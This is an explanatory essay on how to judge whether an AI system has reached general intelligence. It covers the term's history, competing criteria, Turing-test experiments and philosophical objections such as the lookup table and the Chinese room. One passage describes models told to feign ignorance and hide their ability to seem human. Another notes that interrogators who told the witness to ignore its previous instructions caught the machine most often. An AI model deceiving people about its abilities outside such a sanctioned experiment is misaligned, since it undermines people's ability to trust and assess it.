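# Criteria for judging when an AI system has reached general intelligence

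## What a criterion for general intelligence must specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad competence, usually judged by comparison with people. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, so a chess program may beat every human and still be useless for booking a train. People can learn to play card games, fill in tax forms and care for a toddler, and researchers use "AGI" for a machine with something like that range. They disagree about a more precise definition. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Such wide disagreement often arises because people apply different tests to the same machines.

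### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Gubrud worried about arms races between states with fully automated factories and armies, and he wanted a name for the software that would run them. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human intelligence, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He cared that they could replace people, and did not require them to be modelled on a brain or to be "conscious".

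A few years later, a group of AI researchers independently came up with the same words. In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel said in an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that he thought the title too edgy because narrow AI is also real AI. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he passed over the existing term "strong AI" because it implied that a program like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was "weak", and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

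Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, says the new term "artificial general intelligence" caught on with computer scientists who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that implied everyone else's work was frivolous, although much of that work later contributed to advances in machine intelligence.

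Gubrud's idea centers on filling jobs, while Goertzel's centers on learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, quotes Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which describes systems that solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones that they did not know about when they were created. The book also requires some autonomy. A machine trained on records of every existing job might be able to staff Gubrud's factory but fail at the first job that nobody had recorded. The split between tests of useful work and tests of learning has therefore existed from the beginning.

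### Definition, criterion and evidence

A definition of AGI specifies what AGI is, and a criterion specifies what counts as reaching it. Evidence is whatever makes it likely that a particular system meets the criterion.

Driving tests illustrate the difference between a definition, a criterion and evidence. By definition, a competent driver can handle ordinary traffic safely. The criterion is passing the official test, and the evidence is the examiner's marked sheet. Each can go wrong separately. The examiner may have been careless, the test may leave out night driving, and someone may think competence includes changing a wheel. Arguments about AGI often confuse the three. Someone who announces that a model has passed the bar exam is offering evidence, but usually without stating a criterion, and each listener uses their own definition.

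A good definition can also be too imprecise to determine whether a system qualifies. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, treats as a sharper version of the original concept. Before this definition can be used as a test, someone must specify how wide the range has to be and how reliably the agent has to achieve the goals.

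In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested how much the choice of criterion matters by judging one claim against several families of criteria, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under a criterion based on task performance but failed under criteria based on a ladder of capability levels, a psychological profile of abilities, and efficiency of learning. An economic criterion gave no verdict without data on machines replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact pattern deserves little weight, but the exercise still shows that the same system can defensibly be judged AGI under one criterion and not under another.

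Aguilera Briones expects that better machines alone will not end the dispute, because people use the word "intelligence" to praise as well as to describe. That seems right, so people will have to choose a criterion and defend their choice.

### The choices inside a criterion

A criterion must first specify what to measure, because that choice shapes all the others. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions into four families: how many tasks a system can do, how well it transfers skill to new tasks, whether it has every capability on a list, and whether it contains a single mechanism from which intelligence follows. Counting tasks ignores the resources needed to achieve the performance. Definitions based on transfer don't explain learning itself, a list only enumerates capabilities, and the proposed mechanism may be impossible to compute or verify. The newsletter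 essay *agi (disambiguation)* from jasmi.news recounts how definitions have shifted from inner qualities towards what people can measure, above all performance on human jobs. Most tests are now behavioural, like Turing's conversation test, and assess what a system does rather than how it does it.

A criterion must also specify the comparator, the group of people against whom the system is measured. Proposals differ widely on this. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real situations draw on knowledge that people gain through schooling. A team led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety used the well-educated adult, as Fortune (2026) reported. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) compares systems with skilled adults and sets its levels at different percentiles. Todd also prefers skilled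 people, because employers hire specialists. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sets a higher bar, reserving the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months. A definition from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires a system to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills.

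*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) questions whether the human level is the right threshold. It argues that there is no standard set of tasks on which to compare people with machines, no agreed way to combine abilities into one figure, and no fixed budget of time or resources. It adds that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of natural and cultural conditions, so matching humans would not amount to generality in any formal sense. Goertzel likewise told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Todd defends the threshold on practical grounds: an AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, whereas one that can do almost everything a person can do works more like an addition to the workforce. The sceptical argument seems to show that "human-level" and "general" do not mean the same thing, but the human level is still a milestone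 worth watching for, provided the criterion specifies which humans.

A system's level of performance is separate from its breadth. Musser compares a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs trained to predict text), which were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues score performance on one axis and generality on another. Their generality axis has only two positions, narrow and general, and Scientific American pointed out that the paper does not specify how many tasks, or which ones, separate the two. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to the two-way split and proposed five degrees of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Even with more degrees, a criterion must still specify the degree at which the word "AGI" applies, and phrases like "most tasks" or "nearly all" leave that undecided.

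Descriptions of general machine intelligence used to include physical skill. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted machines that would grease a car and have a fight as well as read Shakespeare, and a test often credited to Steve Wozniak requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. According to Mitchell, robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and common definitions of AGI narrowed to cognitive tasks, then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. *Levels of AGI* says physical ability makes a system more general but does not require it. That is compatible with Gubrud's aim of replacing human brains, but cognitive and physical abilities are hard to separate cleanly. Burnell and colleagues present a purely cognitive framework that still lists control of a body or robotic actuators among its abilities.

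Finally, a criterion must specify whether it applies to a language model alone, which takes in text and puts out text, or to the whole system built around it. Products surround the model with a harness, or scaffolding, which is software that gives it inputs, tools and memory and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose the parts and because people will use the whole. They acknowledge that the same model then counts as more intelligent when an engineer improves its harness, and they partly address this by giving the human participants the same tools. Some people argue that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only lacks the right scaffolding. Todd doubts this, and adds that if nobody has built the scaffolding yet, nobody has built AGI yet, which is hard to dispute if the criterion applies to whole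 systems.

### Two systems with the same average

A criterion must also specify whether a weak spot disqualifies a system. AI abilities are *jagged*, meaning that a system can be far above people on one task and below them on another that looks no harder. Moravec's paradox, from 1988, is an early version of this observation. It holds that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. In the example below, a test scores two invented systems on five abilities. Each score is the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms, so 50 is the median person.

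| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Memory | Planning | Social understanding | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System B | 75 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 60 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 50, both systems pass if the rule uses the average. If the rule uses the minimum, so every ability must reach 50, only A passes. If the rule instead requires at least 70 on four of the five abilities, only B passes, even though neither system has changed.

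Using the minimum is appealing for a claim about *general* intelligence, because an assistant with B's profile would perform impressively one day and remember none of it the next. Burnell and colleagues come close to this rule when they write that lagging behind humans in even one of their ten faculties would show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. But if ten abilities varied independently, only about one adult in a thousand (0.5 to the tenth power) would reach the median on all of them. Abilities in people are correlated, so the true share is higher, but many ordinary adults would presumably still fail. A lower floor on each ability, which nearly all adults would clear, seems more sensible, and System B would still fail it.

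All this assumes that the scores are sound. *Contamination* occurs when a system's training data included the test questions or their solutions. Suppose A's reasoning questions had been on the public web, and that on fresh questions A outperforms only 20 per cent of people. Its average drops to 52, still a pass, while its minimum drops to 20, a fail. An average can therefore hide a bad measurement. The usual defence is to keep the questions private. Burnell and colleagues add that an independent third party should audit both tasks and results, since outsiders cannot otherwise check a secret test.

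*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure, and a test can lack it even when every question is new. Suppose B's memory test is about historical events (an example from Burnell and colleagues), and the testers let it search the web. Its score climbs from 0 to 70 because the test now measures searching, and B passes under both the average and the minimum even though it remembers no more than before. Exams designed for people can have the same problem in a subtler form. A person who does well on the bar exam can usually do many related things that the exam doesn't test, so the score is a fair sign of wider ability. Mitchell warns that a machine with the same score may not have those other abilities at all.

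### Why the choice of criterion matters

A loose criterion can distort forecasts in ways that are hard to notice. In older surveys cited by Aguilera Briones, experts gave even odds that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but they did not give even odds of the full automation of labour until 2116. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap seems to come from the wording.

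Company announcements that AGI has arrived are just as loose, and they can change a company's valuation or trigger a contract clause. The company making the announcement has often written the definition too. Aguilera Briones compares this to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is not necessarily wrong but is a poor basis for public trust.

In law, the wording of a definition can decide which systems a rule covers and who is responsible for what they do. Some official strategies and policies already refer to AGI, and Mitchell notes that a different definition could change how those documents apply. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks a regulation that fits all the definitions is "simply impossible".

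Todd prefers to avoid the word where possible and name narrower milestones, such as AI that automates coding, AI that automates AI research, or AI that does most remote work at no more than a skilled person's cost. These are better because each specifies its tasks, and the last also specifies a cost. But they still require the same choices on a smaller scale. "Automates coding" doesn't specify whose coding, or whether a system that writes everything except the hardest tenth meets the milestone.

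## The Turing test and its 2025 results

The best-known criterion for machine intelligence is that people who exchange typed messages with a machine and with a person cannot tell which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it almost half a century before the term "AGI" appeared.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. Answering the original question by looking at how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think" would amount to an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and sends them written questions. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether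 the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman.

In Turing's original test, the machine is compared with a man pretending to be a woman, and it passes if it fools the interrogator as often as he does. Most later experiments use a simpler version in which a person and a machine both claim to be the human. The usual pass mark is 50 per cent, because an interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time.

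Turing also made a forecast that people often mistake for the pass mark. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was part of a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion. In 2014, the organisers of a commemorative event wrongly announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) traces the announcement to the 70 per cent figure and adds that the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving. Turing had become more cautious by 1952, when he said that a machine would need at least another 100 years to pass.

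### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal to any chatbot that fooled half the judges in a three-party game, but no chatbot won it. In 2025 two cognitive scientists released *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which a journal published the following year (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies.

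Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had only eight messages, roughly four questions and four answers.

The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA uses hand-written rules instead of a language model. It picks out keywords in the user's message and turns them into a stock reply, often a question, in the manner of a psychotherapist.

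Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa under two sets of instructions. In the plain version, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they supplied recent news and other background. In the persona version, they added a character for the model to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this character after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

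| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human in 185 of its 254 games, significantly more often than they chose the actual human. They chose LLaMa with the persona about as often as the actual human. With the plain instructions, both models scored clearly below chance among the undergraduates, though not among the Prolific workers.

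A pass of this kind has a statistical weakness. A machine passes when interrogators cannot reliably identify the human, which would also happen if they were bored and guessed at random. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) describes the same problem in an earlier experiment with one witness at a time, which included ELIZA to check whether high scores came from good imitation or from credulous interrogators. In the three-party experiment, interrogators identified ELIZA as the machine about three times in four, so most were paying attention. Some who mistook ELIZA for the human reasoned, sensibly, that it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

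The persona instruction has attracted suspicion because the models did much worse without it. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, making the prompt unnecessary. By this reasoning, the prompt is no more a cheat than ELIZA's rules. That seems right about whether a machine can pass, but the system that passed was a model combined with a character description that people had written for it.

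### Longer games and a contrary result

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Again, both language models passed. Only LLaMa's results can be compared like for like, and its score among Prolific workers dropped from 65 to 56 per cent. With about 150 games at each length, that drop could easily be due to chance.

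Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with a procedure closer to Turing's. They put 185 people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand in supervised rooms, set no time limit, and ran the man-and-woman game as well as the computer game. Interrogators identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 of 37 games. They identified the computer, running GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37. The researchers conclude that claims of a pass are premature and suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes.

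I doubt the time limit explains the result. In the paper's data, the length of a game did not significantly predict whether the interrogator was right, and games with the computer averaged about 14 minutes, slightly less than the games in which GPT-5 passed. The model and its instructions are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and its prompt asked for formal language, close to the opposite of the slang-using persona. The result of the man-and-woman game is arguably more useful. Interrogators were right 43 per cent of the time, which did not differ significantly from guessing, so Turing's own benchmark and the usual 50 per cent mark may be nearly the same in practice.

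In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the test in Finnish, a language in which they expected a model to fail. Finnish makes up little of the text used to train models, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona instructions, and the software gave it the length of the human's answer so that length would not reveal which was the machine. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided, so the model passed under the rule the researchers had registered in advance.

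This result is weaker evidence than the length of the games suggests. Judges asked only about five questions on average, and the test did not include ELIZA to check whether they could catch a poor imitation. With a sample of only 36, the result is also compatible with judges being able to identify the human about two-thirds of the time.

### Hiding ability to seem human

A machine that multiplies nine-digit numbers instantly reveals that it is a machine, so the test rewards a machine for performing worse than it can. Turing anticipated this and answered that the machine could make deliberate mistakes. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong.

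The newer experiments suggest that this matters more now than in 1950. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games were especially likely to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something. The instructions ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish game recommend forgetting details, dodging questions and not understanding too quickly.

One can reply that feigning ignorance convincingly takes knowledge, because the machine has to produce the gaps and slips that an ordinary person would have. Jones and Bergen add that a machine cannot win a three-party game with a few typos, since it has to seem more human than a real person in at least half of the games. I think this successfully defends the test as a measure of social skill. But the test still doesn't show the full extent of what the machine can do, because a machine that plays well hides it.

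### Fallible judges

When judges cannot tell a machine from a person, the two may produce indistinguishable text, or the judges may be missing differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations with more than 3,800 people. Each judge read a short story about something like deception or irony, then two written answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model, with no live conversation.

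The researchers measured how well judges distinguished human answers from AI answers, on a scale where zero means guessing. People scored between 1.1 and 1.4 against GPT-4, but only 0.3 to 0.8 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 when judging the same kind of pairs. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation, length and typos sorted human answers from GPT-5's with about 93 per cent accuracy, which shows that the answers differed in ways people mostly failed to use.

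Similarly, the Finnish judges treated colloquial language as a sign of a human author in 23 exchanges and were right in only two. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, but the few who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions were the most accurate. Better judges would presumably lower the machines' scores. Jones and Bergen propose measuring the effect with specialists in AI or psychology, but none of these experiments recruited any. Turing wanted interrogators who were not experts on machines, and Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists for that reason.

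Replacing the human judges with machines might not fix the test. A language model that identifies GPT-5 by its punctuation has detected a stylistic habit, which a machine could have and still reason as well as anyone. Machine judges are also unreliable outside text. In a spoken version of the test, reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI models classified dialogues correctly about 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent for people. Turing excluded voices from his game so that tone would not help the interrogator, and that rule still seems to matter.

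### French's subcognitive questions

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that an intelligent machine could fail the test simply because it had not lived a human life. He imagined an island where the only flying things are seagulls. Its philosophers test whether something can fly by checking whether it is indistinguishable from a seagull, so helicopters and bats fail.

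French also proposed questions that would expose such a machine. An interrogator might ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a glamorous film star. Most people have an immediate opinion, though few could explain it. French called these questions *subcognitive* because the answers depend on unconscious associations built up over years of having a human body and living among other people. The interrogator would first poll a group of people, then check which witness's ratings were closer to theirs. A machine without a human history could not work out the answers, however well it reasoned.

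Part of this objection fails if passing is only a *sufficient* condition for intelligence, so that failing the test doesn't show a lack of it. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) interprets Turing this way. French's intelligent machine that fails the test is then not a counterexample, just as a helicopter doesn't refute the claim that anything just like a seagull can fly. But his machine does rule out requiring every AGI to pass the test.

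French's stronger claim was that only something with human experience could pass. Language models put this in doubt, since they have no bodies but learn from an enormous amount of text written by people who do. In Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine. However, Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. None of these interrogators used the polled ratings that French's procedure calls for, so it would be a harder test than either of these.

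The comparison can also exclude people. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), one language model questions a fresh copy of another for as long as needed, then tries to pass as that model. This avoids the bias towards human culture but still measures imitation.

### The Lovelace test

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci thought a program could pass the Turing test through trickery. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), they turned Lovelace's remark into a test of originality.

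A machine passes the Lovelace test if it produces something, such as a story, and its designers cannot explain how, even with time and full knowledge of the machine's workings. The machine must also be able to repeat the process, which rules out output caused by hardware faults.

The second condition is hard to apply because it doesn't say how detailed an explanation has to be. The developers of a language model can explain any poem it writes in general terms, by saying that training adjusted billions of numbers that determined the likely next words. If that counts as an explanation, no language model can pass. If the developers have to explain why this poem has this particular image in its third line, they usually can't, so almost any output passes, even a bad one. The verdict also depends on what the developers understand, so better tools for examining models could turn a pass into a failure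 without any change to the machine.

Mark Riedl's *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) drops the requirement that nobody can explain the output. A human evaluator asks for a type of work that meets certain constraints, such as a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl and aliens abduct him, and a referee checks that an average person could produce it. This version is much easier to run, and the evaluator can keep adding constraints until the machine fails. But it measures whether a machine can satisfy unusual requests, which isn't quite originality, and it again relies on a human judge.

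### What a pass is evidence of

Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. This would explain how interrogators could pick GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people. It is also consistent with the lowest scores, where GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA cannot, so the scores don't rank machines by intelligence. GPT-4.5's score also doubled when it was given a character to play, which presumably did not improve its reasoning.

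Passing still takes considerable competence. Sociologists have long run imitation games between human groups, and Segersven and Henttonen report that even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who grew up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. A model that passes in Finnish can do something many people find difficult. It could also stand in for a person in a short exchange without the other party noticing, which matters for customer service and fraud.

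The experiments covered very little of the behaviour that a criterion for AGI should test. This problem is more basic than the philosophical objection, illustrated by John Searle's Chinese room and Ned Block's lookup table, that even perfect behaviour wouldn't prove a system has a mind. Turing expected questions on almost any human endeavour, including chess and arithmetic, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games. A few minutes of small talk can't show whether a system can learn an unfamiliar skill or finish a month-long project. Some forecasting questions therefore require a longer, adversarial Turing test alongside other conditions, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng has proposed a version in which the judge assigns the machine real work.

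## The 2026 argument that language models already have general intelligence

In a Turing test, a judge decides after one short conversation. Another approach is to assess AI systems on everything they have done, in exams, proofs, programs and conversations. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* that this record was enough to show general intelligence. They compared language models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose.

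The best-known version of the argument is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment piece that *Nature* published in February 2026. In it, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. The four authors are Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher of science; Mikhail Belkin, who works on machine learning; Leon Bergen, a linguist (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests); and David Danks, who works on philosophy and AI policy.

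### The steps of the argument

The comment starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It then refines this into "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means performing strongly in those domains. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes and criticises the refined definition.

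To decide how much is sufficient, the authors use paradigm cases, examples that nearly everyone accepts. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary of the comment on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, the authors concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but think we can recognise clear cases without one. Similarly, we can call a man with no hair bald without knowing how many hairs would change the verdict.

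The authors next remove requirements they consider unfair. In an article for their university, Johnson lists four things that general intelligence does not need: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, and superhuman abilities. No individual person is perfect or masters everything, so requiring this of a machine would set a higher standard than we set for people. The machine is therefore compared with an individual, not with humanity as a whole.

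A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on another philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, thinks this comparison is too generous. Under it, a model can be worse than number theorists at number theory and still qualify, because no one person has mastered every field. But a model also has far more data, memory and energy than any one person. The commenter says this is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. That is a fair objection to calling models *efficient*, but a definition based on breadth and depth sets no limit on resources.

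The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent in Jones and Bergen's experiment belongs to this tier. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. According to the 2026 argument, leading models have reached the first two tiers, and the superhuman tier can't be a requirement for general intelligence because few humans reach it.

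The last step is an *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. A pupil who gets one algebra question right may have guessed. If she gets fifty new questions right while working alone, the best explanation is that she can do algebra. The authors say we judge other people's intelligence this way, from their accumulated behaviour and without looking inside their heads, and see no reason to judge machines differently.

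They also reply to several objections. Models learn from far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Models rarely act unprompted, but an oracle that only answered questions, like the one at Delphi, could still be intelligent. Models "hallucinate" (state falsehoods confidently), but people have false memories too.

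The reply about hallucination is the weakest of these. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that models make different kinds of mistakes from people, and another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually tell you where their own answers are shaky. This difference in reliability may not be enough to rule out general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that odd errors do not by themselves show that a system lacks general intelligence. It also argues that excelling at one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show broad ability, so the Nature argument needs evidence from many domains.

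### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation without any intelligence. Programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour, say, with a good reply at each point. When someone types "Did you sleep well?", the machine finds that opening in its table and prints the stored reply, perhaps "Badly, the neighbours had a party". For each later question, it looks up the whole conversation so far. The machine would talk as well as its programmers without ever working anything out.

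A lookup table with a reply to everything an interrogator might type would be too large to build. Suppose the interrogator sends four messages of 100 characters each, and that sensible English leaves about two real options for each character. The table would then need around 2<sup>400</sup> entries, or roughly 10<sup>120</sup>, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

The table does show that intelligent behaviour is possible without intelligence, which is a problem for anyone who defines intelligence purely by what a system can do. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics who commented on both blogs, uses the table to make this objection to the authors' opening definition.

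The thought experiment of a lookup table that converses well doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence. Seeing rain is a good reason to take an umbrella, even though a vivid dream of a rainy street could look exactly the same. No lookup table of the required size can exist, so we can rule it out as the explanation for any good conversation we actually have.

Maudlin replies that the size is irrelevant. Once we know that an unintelligent system can produce the behaviour, how large it must be is an open question, and he thinks language models prove that it can be fairly small. However, this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the claim in dispute.

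A more useful question is whether language models work somewhat like lookup tables. One commenter on Leiter Reports says there are strong theoretical reasons to think they only *interpolate*, meaning they fill gaps between examples they have seen and cannot go beyond those examples. He adds that most human work, including science, is interpolation too.

Another commenter, who has co-written reviews of research on the inner workings of models, doubts that the distinction is useful, because text can vary in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the range of the training examples. He also points to *induction heads*, small mechanisms found inside language models. When a word reappears in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to repeat whatever followed that word earlier. This works even for invented words, so the model can't have stored the answer during training.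 An induction head is far too simple to be general intelligence, but unlike anything in Block's table, it is a procedure that works on new material.

### Searle's Chinese room

In a 1980 thought experiment about understanding, John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He follows the rules to choose which symbols to write in response, going only by their shapes, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program is never enough for understanding.

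Searle's argument is broader than Block's because it applies to every program, however it works. Under Block's argument, you can reject the lookup table because of how it works inside and still accept a program that reasons step by step. If Searle is right, neither a model's behaviour nor evidence about its internal mechanisms would establish that it understands.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. A single brain cell doesn't understand Chinese either, and perhaps the understanding belongs to the whole room. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

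It is hard to know how much to trust this intuition. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each word it produces. At one multiplication per second, Searle would take about 3,000 years per word. Few people have reliable intuitions about what a process like that would or wouldn't understand.

The Chinese room also leaves part of the Nature argument unchallenged. By Searle's own description, the room can answer any question, so it has plenty of breadth and depth if these are judged only by performance. His conclusion matters if a "cognitive ability" must include understanding. The authors seem to need a view on this when they discuss *world models*, internal representations of how things work. They say that having one requires only being able to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. Ali Hasan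 points out on Daily Nous that this conflicts with Searle's argument, and that the authors do not address the conflict. The room could correctly say that a glass would break if dropped, and Searle would still deny that anything in the room knew what a glass was.

### How a system's origin affects the evidence

Maudlin's main objection is that we should not draw the same conclusion from the same behaviour when we know that the causes differ. He gives the example of an apple in a grocery store. A quick look is enough to tell that it grew on a tree, unless you know that many people have been making convincing fake fruit and that you may be looking at some of it.

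This effect can be large. Suppose that at a quick glance, every real apple and nine out of ten wax ones look real. An apple that looks real would then be real about 99.9 per cent of the time in a shop where one apple in a thousand is wax, but only about 11 per cent of the time in a theatre's props workshop where nine in ten are wax.

When a person talks sensibly about physics, we know that they have a human brain and probably aren't reading from a phone. But developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing so that it produces similar text, so we would expect it to sound like a physicist whether or not it is intelligent. Salvaggio similarly calls it circular to use the same tests to build and evaluate a system.

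Maudlin's general principle seems right. Taking account of how something was made isn't bias, though the authors describe their approach as avoiding bias against machines. However, the principle only means that we need more evidence. Suppose you bite the apples in the props workshop, and only one wax apple in a thousand would pass as real. An apple that passes is then real about 99 per cent of the time, even though most apples in the workshop are wax.

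Behaviour is stronger evidence of general intelligence when imitation would be unlikely to produce it. Correctly solving new olympiad problems is therefore much stronger evidence than sounding like a mathematician, which is weak evidence. The commenter who cited induction heads notes that developers now also have models practise on large numbers of problems and reward them for correct answers, so models no longer learn only by copying human text.

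Maudlin would not accept even this. When another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough, he said output alone could not, and cited the lookup table again. But the fruit example doesn't support such a strong conclusion, and the lookup table shows only that a mistake is possible.

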